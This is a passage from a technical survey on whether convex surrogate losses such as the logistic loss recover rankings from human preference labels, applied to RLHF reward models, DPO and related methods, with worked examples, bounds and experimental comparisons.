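A label that is positive 10% of the time then has almost three times the weight of one that is positive half the time. If there are two labels and the instance fully determines both, the ranking follows the label with the larger weight whenever they conflict. Lukasik and colleagues call this label dictatorship. In a test on bank customers, they measured how often the model ranked a positive instance above a negative one for each of two labels. The lower of the two figures was 0.562 when they combined labels and 0.555 when they combined losses.

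These results favour combining labels, but they don't show that repeated labels are worth collecting. They also don't apply to repeated judgements by interchangeable judges. In that case η_l and π_l are the same for every l, and both methods give the same ranking.

For normalized wins, new instances with one comparison each are enough if the model has one output for each ordered pair of items, but not if a convex loss trains one score per item. Cheng and Duchi consider another way to avoid repeated labelling, which is to combine an instance's label with those of its nearest neighbours in the data. With comparisons, this works only if similar instances have similar comparison probabilities.

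## What reward models learn from human preference labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, uses the kind of data that the impossibility theorems cover. A language model writes several responses to a prompt, and a judge picks the better of two. The responses are the items. A reward model takes the prompt and one response and returns that response's score, called the reward. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing the logistic loss on score differences. Most pairs get only one label, and Jha (2026) notes in *Whose Gold?* that few datasets have several labels per pair and also record who gave each one.

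A second stage then trains the language model, which this literature calls the policy. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y, and π_ref(y) for the same probability before this stage. Training maximizes

(average reward of responses drawn from π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started.

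### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model but keeps the loss. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the derivation. The policy that maximizes the objective above is

π(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

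Z is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. DPO therefore uses s_i = β log(π(y_i) / π_ref(y_i)) as the score of response i and minimizes log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))) when a judge prefers i to j.

An unrestricted policy can produce any score differences, since π can be proportional to π_ref e^(s/β) for any s. The probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes the overall level of the scores, but the logistic loss does not depend on that level. The impossibility theorems therefore apply to DPO as well as to reward models. They also cover two variants that Raheja and Pochhi list, SLiC-HF with the hinge loss and IPO with (s_i − s_j − 1)², because both losses are convex functions of the score difference. If judges compare all pairs equally often, minimizing IPO's expected loss makes its scores proportional to net wins.

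### Predicting one pair at a time

Predicting which of two responses a judge will prefer is a less ambitious goal than ranking. A pair predictor f takes both responses together as input and returns a number, which is positive if f predicts that the first will win. Its predictions need not form a ranking, since it can predict that response 1 beats response 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure such a predictor by its contextual preference accuracy, the probability that it agrees with a random judgement, counting ties as half. They show that with an unrestricted pair predictor, the logistic loss is Fisher-consistent for this target. If A(f) is the accuracy, L(f) the expected logistic loss, and A* and L* are the best possible values, then

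A* − A(f) ≤ √2 · √(L(f) − L*).

The proof treats each pair as a binary classification problem. Let η be the probability that the first response wins and q = σ(f) the predicted probability. A prediction on the wrong side of 1/2 lowers accuracy by |2η − 1|, which is at most 2|η − q|. The excess logistic loss is the KL divergence between η and q, and by Pinsker's inequality, |η − q| is at most the square root of half that divergence. Averaging over pairs gives the bound. Wills and colleagues present this bound as a standard consequence of binary classification theory.

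In the running example, the best pair predictor follows all three majorities and agrees with 94% of judgements. The best ranking has to contradict one majority and agrees with 84%. Both are scored on the same judgements in the same way, so the 10-point difference comes entirely from requiring a ranking.

For DPO, high accuracy on this measure means that training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, but the policy may still give the other one more often. If π_ref gives the worse response ten times as often as the better one and training reduces this to five times, the pair counts as correct, even if both probabilities have fallen.

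### Log-odds around a triangle

Reward models and DPO both restrict the predictor to a difference of scores. Such differences cancel around any three responses:

(s_1 − s_2) + (s_2 − s_3) + (s_3 − s_1) = 0.

To match every win rate exactly, the log-odds of the comparisons must add up to zero in the same way. Let f*(y, y′) be the log-odds that judges prefer y to y′. Wills and colleagues define the curl of a triangle as

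f*(y_1, y_2) + f*(y_2, y_3) + f*(y_3, y_1),

and the triangle-curl I as the average of its square over three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. I is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

If the scores are unrestricted, the lowest excess logistic loss they can reach is at most I/24. It is at least δ²I/6 if all true and predicted win rates lie strictly between δ and 1 − δ. Both bounds come from the score differences that best approximate f* in mean square, which leave an average squared error of I/3. The second derivative of the logistic loss, σ(1 − σ), is at most 1/4, and half of 1/4 times I/3 gives the upper bound of I/24. In the range allowed for the lower bound, the second derivative is at least δ(1 − δ), so that bound can be raised to δ(1 − δ)I/6.

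Preferences that form a cycle always have curl, but preferences without a cycle can have it too. Suppose that response 1 beats 2 in 90% of comparisons, 2 beats 3 in 90%, and 1 beats 3 in only 60%. The majorities agree on the order 1, 2, 3. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two rates imply that 1 beats 3 in 98.8% of comparisons. The curl, computed from the log-odds, is 2.20 + 2.20 − 0.41 ≈ 3.99. If judges compare all pairs equally often, the logistic loss is lowest at the scores (0.76, 0, −0.76).

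| Comparison | True win rate | Log-odds | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 90% | 2.20 | 68% |
| 2 over 3 | 90% | 2.20 | 68% |
| 1 over 3 | 60% | 0.41 | 82% |

All three fitted rates are far off, but their order is correct for pairwise disagreement and for net wins. Normalized wins are 1.3, 0.8 and 0.9, so the correct order under that target would be 1, 3, 2. With three equally likely responses, 2/9 of random triples contain all three, and the rest have no curl, so I ≈ 3.54. The excess loss is 0.089, which lies between the lower bound of 0.006 (0.053 with δ(1 − δ)) and the upper bound of 0.147.

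Conversely, if each response beats the next in 51% of comparisons around a cycle, I is only about 0.003, but every ranking contradicts a majority. Triangle-curl therefore measures how badly the Bradley–Terry model fits, not how badly the scores rank. In the 90–90–60 example, combining the upper bound with the square-root bound implies only that scores lose at most 54 points of accuracy, although they actually lose none.

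These win rates could not come from one population of judges who each hold a fixed ranking. Such a judge can agree with at most two of the statements "1 beats 2", "2 beats 3" and "3 beats 1", so the three win rates can add up to at most 2, but here they add up to 2.2. These rates would require judges who apply different standards to different pairs, or a different group of judges for each pair.

Measuring triangle-curl requires several labels for each pair of items in a triangle, because a single label gives no estimate of the log-odds. If all the labels for a pair agree, the estimated log-odds are infinite, which the bounds exclude. Wills and colleagues leave constructing an estimator to future work.

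### What the fit recovers when the Bradley–Terry model fails

Pukdee and colleagues describe exactly what the logistic loss does in that case. Write η_ij for the win rate of i over j. The expected loss equals a constant plus

Σ (p_ij + p_ji) · KL(η_ij ‖ σ(s_i − s_j)), summed over pairs.

Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true win rates, giving more weight to pairs that judges compare more often. In the running example, the logistic order is 1, 2, 3. If judges had the same preferences but compared all pairs equally often, the order would be 3, 1, 2. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise observes that when people's pooled preferences form a cycle, the response that RLHF favours depends on which comparisons are in the dataset.

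Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way to collect data that always fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly. One generator writes the winning response and another independently writes the losing one. If they write a response y with probabilities p₊(y) and p₋(y), respectively, its score is log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). Developers collect data this way when they pair the outputs of a "good" model with those of a "bad" one. The scores reflect which generator was more likely to write a response, so a response that both are equally likely to write has a score of zero, however much people like it.

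When judges compare all pairs equally often, the logistic loss ranks items by net wins, which is the Borda order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought this result to RLHF, and credit similar earlier work by Rajkumar and Agarwal. They also showed that it still holds with a penalty on large scores. They studied hidden context, which is anything that affects a judge's choice but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the judge is. In one hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from customers who mostly have high incomes. These customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions the grant less, even though the students who need it depend on that information.

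*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a small example in which the Borda order differs from the majority order. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. Three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins 7 judgements, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks red first. But three of the five people prefer blue to each of the other colours. The order blue, red, green contradicts 4 of the 15 judgements, while the Borda order contradicts 5. Normalized wins also put blue first. The logistic loss thus gives the correct order for net wins but the wrong order for the other two targets, even though each person's ranking is consistent and the majorities form no cycle.

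The Borda count also rewards misreporting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the three people who like blue best pretended to prefer green to red, red would win only 4 judgements and blue would come first.

### Pooling people who disagree

RLHF fits one reward function to everyone's labels. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much this can reduce average satisfaction. In their model, each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and compares responses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, preferring y to y′ with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))). Here β measures how reliably users choose the response they like better and is unrelated to the KL penalty. The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

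Some distortion is unavoidable if each user makes one comparison. Take β = 5, and suppose that response a has utility 1 for 19.9% of users and 0 for the rest, while every other response has utility 0 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. Every pair of responses then splits 50–50, so the labels contain no information about which response is a. Yet a has an average utility of about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others. The labels understate how strongly the minority prefers a because σ flattens out for large utility differences. No loss function can recover the missing information from the labels, so this failure is unrelated to convexity.

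With many responses, the worst-case distortion of any method is at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

or about 2.5 when β = 5. Without a KL constraint, RLHF picks the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most the square of this number, about 6.4. With a KL constraint, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. In the example that proves this, judges mostly compare responses a and b with a third response c, which the original policy hardly ever gives. The comparisons with c determine the scores of a and b and put them in the wrong order, much as in the 2010 counterexample, and the policy can then choose only between those two.

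That example requires the comparison data to differ sharply from the original policy's outputs. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that when the two distributions match, a case Gölz and colleagues had left open, RLHF does nearly as well as the best possible policy. When the distributions differ, RLHF does moderately worse unless the mismatch is extreme. Diversity alone is therefore not enough to make RLHF fail badly on average utility.

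*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the excess logistic loss into two parts. Embedding loss arises when the model's representation merges responses that people distinguish. Agreement cost arises when no scores fit the pooled preferences among the responses that the representation keeps apart. In the paper's example, response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each in two-thirds of comparisons. A coarse representation merges responses 1 and 3, and a finer one separates all three.

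The finer representation reveals the cycle but doesn't increase the total loss. Equal scores are best with either representation, and the excess loss is 0.057 per comparison. This excess is entirely embedding loss with the coarse representation and entirely agreement cost with the finer one. A finer representation still allows every reward function that the coarser one allowed, so it cannot raise the lowest possible expected loss. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and other data, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of dimensions. Such a minimum must come from how the rewards were fitted or from representations that do not refine one another.

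The same cycle extends the 2012 impossibility result to judges who are individually consistent. The cycle arises when a third of the judges hold each of the rankings 1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 1; and 3, 1, 2. Each of these orders contradicts 4/9 of the judgements, and the other three orders each contradict 5/9. The best orders disagree about 1 and 2, but swapping those items in any best order where they are adjacent gives a worse order. The 2012 proof also requires every order to be the only best one for some population, and this holds when all the judges in a population share that ranking. So no convex loss is consistent for pairwise disagreement, even if every judge has a fixed ranking and judges compare all pairs equally often.

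### Social-choice axioms and linear rewards

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests RLHF against two axioms from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires the reward model to rank a above b if everyone prefers a to b. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and the reward model can represent it, the reward model produces it. The paper proves that fitting rewards with a convex loss of the usual kind, including the logistic and hinge losses, violates both axioms.

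Their theorem assumes that the reward is linear in a fixed list of features. Without this assumption, and when every pair is compared equally often, the logistic loss gives the Borda order, which satisfies Pareto optimality. The Pareto failure is therefore due to the linear model. A unanimous preference can depend on a weight that also affects disputed comparisons, and the weight that fits the disputed comparisons better may reverse the unanimous preference. The majority axiom fails even with unrestricted rewards, as in the colours example. A ranking that agrees with every majority also minimizes pairwise disagreement, so this failure is a case of the inconsistency known since 2010.

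Replacing individual labels with majority preferences satisfies the majority axiom but not Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule that depends only on majorities can guarantee Pareto optimality, and they construct a more elaborate rule that satisfies both axioms. Later work offers simpler methods. According to Dong and colleagues, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* satisfies both by reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) writes the axioms as constraints of a linear program, so any solution satisfies them. These methods require knowing which preferences are unanimous or held by a majority, which can't be determined from one label per pair.

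Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works well if it violates such basic axioms, and showed that it satisfies the majority axiom under mild assumptions. Dong and colleagues summarize the key assumption as one evaluator per comparison. If each pair has a single label and the labels contain no cycle, an unrestricted logistic fit can follow all of them. But Fisher consistency concerns the whole population, whereas this fit agrees with whoever happened to label each pair. A different draw of judges could give another order.

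### How much judges disagree

Jha recently found a lot of disagreement in MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each of 10,461 comparisons among the outputs of six language models. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the comparisons. On the 2,885 comparisons where each group was unanimous, which are probably the easier ones, the groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The two groups still ranked the six models identically. Jha estimates that with ten models in the same range of win rates, switching groups would change the ranking with probability 0.86.

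Ties account for much of this kind of disagreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same 120 pairs of answers. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 63% of the disagreements, one person saw a tie and the other saw a winner. *TaP* (2025), which also allowed ties, reports higher agreement, close to 80% on 300 samples.

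People also change their preferences when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response as before in 68.0% of them. They did so in 73.9% of comparisons where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. These percentages are rough because there were so few people and comparisons.

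Annotators can disagree about a pair of responses without violating the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts split labels when the two responses have similar scores. Detecting a violation requires at least three responses to the same prompt and several labels on every pair. These labels are expensive to collect from people, so much of the evidence on preference cycles comes from language models acting as judges, which are cheap to use.

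*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested LLM judges on long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of triples. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four older models compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, 33% to 50% of the documents had at least one three-way cycle. On the worst document, 30.4% of one judge's triples were cyclic, which is above the rate expected from coin flips.

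A judge can produce cycles without being confused. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains apparent cycles in models' choices as a mixture of several coherent orderings, just as pooling consistent people can produce a cycle. For human groups, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under a probabilistic model of people's preferences, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But with many responses, that cycle may involve only poor ones that no policy would choose.

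### Remedies that researchers have tried

Collecting several labels per pair helps only if training combines them in the right way. Suppose a share a of the judges prefers i to j, and training uses this share as a soft label:

a log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))) + (1 − a) log(1 + e^(s_i − s_j)).

This is the average of the single-label losses, so it has the same expectation and leads to the same ranking, with less noise. A majority vote is not an average, so it can change the ranking. In the colour example, suppose the judges for each pair are random draws from a large population with the same preferences. With three judges per vote, blue beats red 64.8% of the time and red stays first. With five, blue beats red 68.3% of the time, which is above the two-thirds needed to put blue first.

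Other methods represent the disagreement among annotators. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains several reward functions so that the share scoring one response above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimated a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score, using data in which some judges rated helpfulness and others harmlessness. The distributions showed where the two conflicted, and choosing responses cautiously in those cases made the reward model much less likely to favor responses that comply with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

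Pairwise preference models predict each comparison from both responses instead of giving each response a single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested two such models, GPM and HRC, on artificial data built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on several qualities. Three responses formed a cycle because each pair was compared on a different quality, and a fourth response beat them all. Both models first learned which response was dominant, reaching 75% accuracy, and then learned the cycle, reaching up to 100%. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most five of the six pairs right, or 83%.

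GPM failed to learn the cycle when it represented each response by only two numbers. In two dimensions, GPM predicts a winner from the direction in which one response's vector must turn to reach the other's. Three responses that form a cycle need vectors spread around the whole circle, but another response that beats all three would require their vectors to lie within one half of the circle, so two dimensions can't represent both. The experiment shows that these models can represent cycles, but because the cycles were built into the data, it doesn't show that representing them improves a chatbot.

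One way to choose a response with a pairwise model is to rank the candidates in the order that disagrees least with the pairwise preferences. Finding that order is NP-hard in general but easy for a short list. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* computed it exactly for eight summarization systems and compared the results with human ratings of coherence. For one judge, the exact order agreed with the human ratings better than any of the four other methods tested, but for the other three judges it did no better than counting wins.

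Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy, which is an equilibrium of a two-player game. The impossibility theorems do not apply to it because it learns win rates and outputs probabilities instead of ordering the answers by score. In the running example without a KL penalty, the equilibrium gives answer 1 with probability 1/4 and answers 2 and 3 with probability 3/8 each. These probabilities depend only on the win rates, not on how often judges compared each pair. In the colour example, the policy always answers blue. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method has the lowest worst-case distortion possible with one comparison per user, with or without a KL constraint, though RLHF may do as well on a given dataset.

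### When the impossibility matters in practice

If the data contain only two responses per prompt, an unrestricted reward model faces a separate binary problem for each prompt, and minimizing the logistic loss solves it. Cycles and triangle-curl can arise only when judges compare at least three responses to the same prompt. The impossibility result also doesn't matter when the Bradley–Terry model holds, regardless of the sampling, or when the developer wants the Borda order and judges compare all pairs equally often.

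The problem matters when a developer ranks many responses to a prompt and wants an order that follows majorities. As the colours example shows, it can arise without cycles or irrational judges. It also matters for leaderboards of language models. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by public votes, fits a Bradley–Terry model and deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often. When preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, showing some chatbots more often can change the ranking even if no voter changes their mind.

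RLHF and DPO need accurate score differences as well as the right order, because the sizes of the differences determine how often the policy gives each response. In the 90–90–60 example, the fitted scores of responses 1 and 2 differ by 0.76, but the true log-odds of preferring response 1 to response 2 are 2.20. If the original policy gives both equally often and the weight on the KL penalty is 0.5, the trained policy gives response 1 about 4.5 times as often as response 2. With a score difference of 2.20, it would give response 1 about 81 times as often. Fisher consistency for a ranking target allows either result, because the order is the same.

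## Models that cannot represent every function

Fisher consistency assumes that the scores for each prompt can be chosen separately. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that improves one ranking can worsen another. Minimizing the surrogate loss may lead to a different trade-off between those rankings than minimizing the task loss.

This can happen even with two responses per prompt, where the logistic loss is Fisher-consistent. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and sees only prompts A and B. On prompt A, which supplies 60% of the judgements, the better response leads by θ. On prompt B, the better response leads by −3θ. Judges always pick the better response. A positive θ then contradicts 40% of the judgements, and a negative θ contradicts 60%. The expected logistic loss is

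0.6 log(1 + e^(−θ)) + 0.4 log(1 + e^(3θ)),

which has its minimum at θ ≈ −0.30, the worse choice. The score difference for prompt B changes three times as fast with θ, so prompt B has more influence on the fit despite having fewer judgements.

### H-consistency and the minimizability gap

H-consistency adapts the theory to a restricted class H, the set of scoring functions that a model can represent. It compares a function's losses with the lowest achievable within H, rather than the lowest achievable by any function. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong apply it to preference learning, with pairwise disagreement as the target loss and one pair per judgement.

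The example above shows that a function whose surrogate loss is close to the lowest in H may not have a task loss close to the lowest in H. H-consistency bounds therefore include a correction called the minimizability gap. It is the lowest average loss that a single function in H can achieve, minus the lowest average loss achievable by choosing a function from H separately for each pair. In the example, for each pair, some θ ranks it correctly, but no θ ranks both pairs correctly, so the gap is 0.4 for the task loss and about 0.65 for the logistic loss.

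Let R*_H and R*_φ,H be the lowest task and surrogate losses in H, and M and M_φ the corresponding gaps. A surrogate is H-consistent if there is a concave, non-decreasing function Γ with Γ(0) = 0 such that, for every f in H and every distribution,

R(f) − R*_H + M ≤ Γ(R_φ(f) − R*_φ,H + M_φ).

With the gaps added, both sides measure the excess over the best result for each pair separately. If M_φ is large, the right side stays large even when training finds the best function in H, so the bound guarantees little.

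Mohri and Zhong's statement that the gaps vanish when H contains every function holds for pair predictors but not for scores. In the running example, requiring a ranking lowers accuracy by 10 points, so M = 0.10 even with unrestricted scores. The gap for the logistic loss is about 0.36. The square-root bound that Wills and colleagues use is an H-consistency bound for unrestricted scores, with Γ(t) = √(2t). The logistic loss satisfies this bound but is not Fisher-consistent for pairwise disagreement.

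### When some responses must get nearly equal scores

Mohri and Zhong's negative result makes three assumptions about H:

- For every ε > 0, there is a prompt with two responses whose scores differ by less than ε under every function in H. They call this equicontinuity, in a weaker sense than the usual one.
- For any pair of responses, some function in H ranks them correctly.
- H contains the function that scores everything zero.

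They argue that neural networks satisfy the first assumption because these networks are continuous and must give near-synonyms similar scores. By the theorem, if a bound is valid and its Γ is non-decreasing and continuous at zero, then Γ must be at least 1 everywhere. Such a bound is useless because the ranking error never exceeds 1.

The proof uses a distribution with a single pair, whose scores differ by less than ε under every function in H. Judges always prefer the second response. The convention in the paper counts a tie as a prediction that the first response wins, so the zero function has an error of 1, while the best function in H has an error of 0. For a surrogate g(s_i − s_j) with g continuous and non-increasing, the zero function has a loss of g(0), and no function in H gets below g(ε). A valid bound therefore requires

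1 ≤ Γ(g(0) − g(ε)).

As ε goes to zero, g(0) − g(ε) also goes to zero, so Γ(0) ≥ 1. For example, with the logistic loss and ε = 0.01, the excess loss is at most 0.005 while the error is 1.

This rules out a single bound for all distributions, which is much weaker than showing that training fails on some distribution. In the proof, every function with a logistic loss below g(0) ranks the pair correctly, and H contains such functions, so minimizing the loss accurately enough gives the right order for each ε. However, no single accuracy works for all pairs. The 2012 theorem is stronger in this respect because it gives one distribution such that every convex loss fails either on it or on a nearby distribution.

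The abstract of *Mind the Gap* also claims that the ranking error can stay arbitrarily high as the surrogate loss goes to zero. This is false for the logistic loss. Every contradicted or tied judgement has a loss of at least log 2, so the error is at most the average loss divided by log 2. In the proof, the loss stays close to log 2 instead of approaching zero.

The assumptions also exclude some realistic models. If H allows multiplying all scores by any positive number, a function that gives two items different scores can be scaled to make the difference any size, so equicontinuity fails. Yet the paper's later results assume that language models allow this scaling. Equicontinuity also fails if there are only finitely many prompts and responses, as there are for text of limited length. Each pair then has a positive maximum score difference, and the smallest of these maxima is also positive,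 though it could be so small that the resulting bound is useless in practice.

### Restoring a bound with a margin

A bound becomes possible if every function in H separates every pair by at least a margin γ, and H contains functions that separate each pair by exactly γ in either direction. For a convex, non-increasing g, Mohri and Zhong prove an H-consistency bound with

Γ(t) = t / (g(−γ) − g(γ)).

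To see why, suppose the first response in a pair has a win rate η above 1/2. A function that ranks the pair wrongly has a score difference of −γ or less, so its expected loss is at least η g(−γ) + (1 − η) g(γ). A correct function with a difference of exactly γ has an expected loss of η g(γ) + (1 − η) g(−γ). The wrong order therefore increases the surrogate loss by at least (2η − 1)(g(−γ) − g(γ)) and the ranking error by exactly 2η − 1.

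For DPO, write the loss as g(t) = log(1 + e^(−βt)), where t is the difference between the two log-ratios of policy to reference probability. Then

g(−γ) − g(γ) = log((1 + e^(βγ)) / (1 + e^(−βγ))) = βγ,

so the coefficient is 1/(βγ). With β = 0.1 and γ = 2, it is 5. If both gaps are zero, an excess loss of 0.01 then limits the excess ranking error to 0.05.

Most neural networks can't meet this condition. If a continuous model prefers response A on one prompt and response B on another, the difference between their scores must pass through zero as the prompt varies continuously from the first to the second. Mohri and Zhong therefore move the margin into the loss, replacing g(t) with g(t − γ). Their bound for the shifted loss has a coefficient of 1/g(−γ) and an extra term, the margin approximation gap.

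They show that this term vanishes when some function in H ranks every judgement correctly and H allows free scaling. With noisy labels, it does not vanish. Suppose a share e of judges holds the minority view on a pair, and the scores differ by u in favour of the majority. The expected shifted loss is

(1 − e) g(u − γ) + e g(−u − γ) ≥ e [g(u − γ) + g(−u − γ)] ≥ 2e g(−γ),

where the last step uses convexity. Dividing by g(−γ) and subtracting the unavoidable error e leaves at least e. So even with perfect optimization, the bound allows twice the lowest possible error on each pair, whatever the margin.

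If scores can be scaled freely, consistency doesn't require a margin, because the square-root bound holds without one, though Mohri and Zhong describe a margin as necessary. A margin also doesn't affect the older impossibility results for unrestricted scores.

### Margins that depend on the responses

A fixed margin demands the same separation for near-synonyms as for very different answers. Structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) makes the margin proportional to a distance d(y, y′) between the responses:

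log(1 + e^(−(βt − τ d(y, y′)))).

The distance can come from text embeddings, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, or the gap between their scores under another reward model. The theorem for this variant assumes that each pair's loss is divided by the loss at minus the pair's margin. The SA-DPO objective omits this weighting, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it.

Two experiments compare SA-DPO with DPO and SimPO, which uses a fixed margin and no reference policy. One trained Llama-3-8B on 20,000 examples from UltraFeedback, and the other trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, a smaller preference dataset. Both used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. SA-DPO measured distance with embeddings, and its average margin matched SimPO's margin of 0.7. The table gives the share of test pairs ranked correctly, averaged over five runs.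 The median distance separates "distinct" pairs from "ambiguous" ones.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, ambiguous | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, ambiguous | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

The Qwen models also answered 200 held-out conversational prompts. No people judged the answers, but PairRM, a model that compares answers, rated SA-DPO's answer above DPO's 58.5% of the time (95% confidence interval about 52% to 65%).

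SA-DPO's advantage is consistent, but these tests don't show that the theorem explains it. SimPO has a different margin from SA-DPO and also lacks a reference policy. In a controlled test on 100 pairs of nearly identical responses, DPO ended with a loss of 0.170 and a score difference of about 1.70, while SA-DPO ended with 0.003 and about 6.32. SA-DPO thus separated the paired responses more than DPO did, although it is designed to separate them less. Its lower loss can't come from a relaxed margin, because DPO has no margin.

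Mohri and Zhong also recommend losses that grow faster for badly misordered pairs, such as the cubic hinge, max(1 − t, 0)³. With a margin of 1 on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, accuracy reached 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for the squared loss of IPO and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. Accuracy this high on noisy human labels probably reflects memorized training data. The cubic hinge's theoretical advantage can also reverse when labels are noisy. If 30% of judges hold the minority view and scores are unrestricted, the margin approximation gap is 0.58 for the cubic hinge and 0.30 for the ordinary hinge.

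### Linear classifiers fitted to single labels

Cheng and Duchi study classification with restricted classes of models, where minimizing the loss exactly can give a worse classifier than the best in the class, unlike in the single-pair proof above. Their Proposition 4 concerns linear models for binary classification, which predict the sign of θ_1 x_1 + θ_2 x_2 + … for an input x. They assume that some direction θ* predicts the more probable label for every input, so the class contains a best possible classifier. For any convex margin loss that is consistent when all functions are allowed, they construct data on which the fitted θ is as close to perpendicular to θ* as one likes and makes more errors than θ*.

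For the logistic loss, the construction mostly uses two inputs, (1/6, 0) and (−1/12, 1/b), where b is a large number. Their labels are +1 with probability 2/3 and 1/3 respectively, so the sign of the first coordinate gives the best prediction. The logistic loss, however, also tries to match the probabilities, which requires scores of log 2 and −log 2. The only θ that gives both is

θ = (6 log 2, −(b/2) log 2).

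With b = 1,200, this is about 89.4 degrees away from the best direction, (1, 0).

This θ still classifies both inputs correctly. The extra errors come from a small share of normally distributed inputs, which Cheng and Duchi add to make (1, 0) the only best direction. This share must shrink as b grows, because otherwise the large scores that θ gives these inputs would add too much to the loss. A nearly perpendicular direction may therefore increase the error only slightly, and the proposition gives no minimum for that increase.

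This classification result also applies to linear reward models if x is the difference between two responses' features. Even when the majority preferences contain no cycles, the logistic fit can disagree with some of them although another linear reward agrees with them all.

Proposition 5 concerns logistic regression with three or more classes and normally distributed features. The labels follow the logistic model exactly, except in a small region where all classes are equally likely. Any prediction is optimal in that region, so the original parameters still give the best classifier. Cheng and Duchi prove, under a technical condition, that arbitrarily small regions can change the direction of the fitted parameters and not just their length. With two classes and normal features, a misspecified probability curve changes only the length, which doesn't affect predictions. The proof of Proposition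 5 also implies that the change in direction shrinks to zero as the region does, so a slight misspecification causes only a slight error.

### Majority votes in the limit

Replacing single labels with majority votes among m labels fixes both failures as m grows. Theorem 2 covers any number of classes and any set of functions that contains a best classifier and allows free scaling. It assumes that almost every input has a unique most probable label, and that the surrogate is Fisher-consistent and approaches zero as the correct class's score rises far above the others. Under these conditions, minimizing the surrogate on majority votes brings the classification error to its minimum as m grows.

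In the two-input example, the vote makes the labels of those two inputs nearly certain, so any direction that classifies both correctly can bring their loss close to zero with large enough scores. The direction that best fits the two inputs is unchanged, but the rare, normally distributed inputs now determine the fitted direction. The rarer these inputs are, the more labels it takes for them to do so.

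Theorem 3 covers linear logistic regression with normal features. The true probabilities can follow any rule under which the class with the highest true score is also the most probable. As m grows, the length of the fitted parameter vector goes to infinity and its direction converges to the true one. Neither theorem gives a bound on how large m must be. For ranking, Theorem 2 applies if each pair is treated as a separate binary problem and some reward in the class agrees with the majority on every pair. It doesn't apply when the majorities form a cycle, because no reward can agree with all of them.

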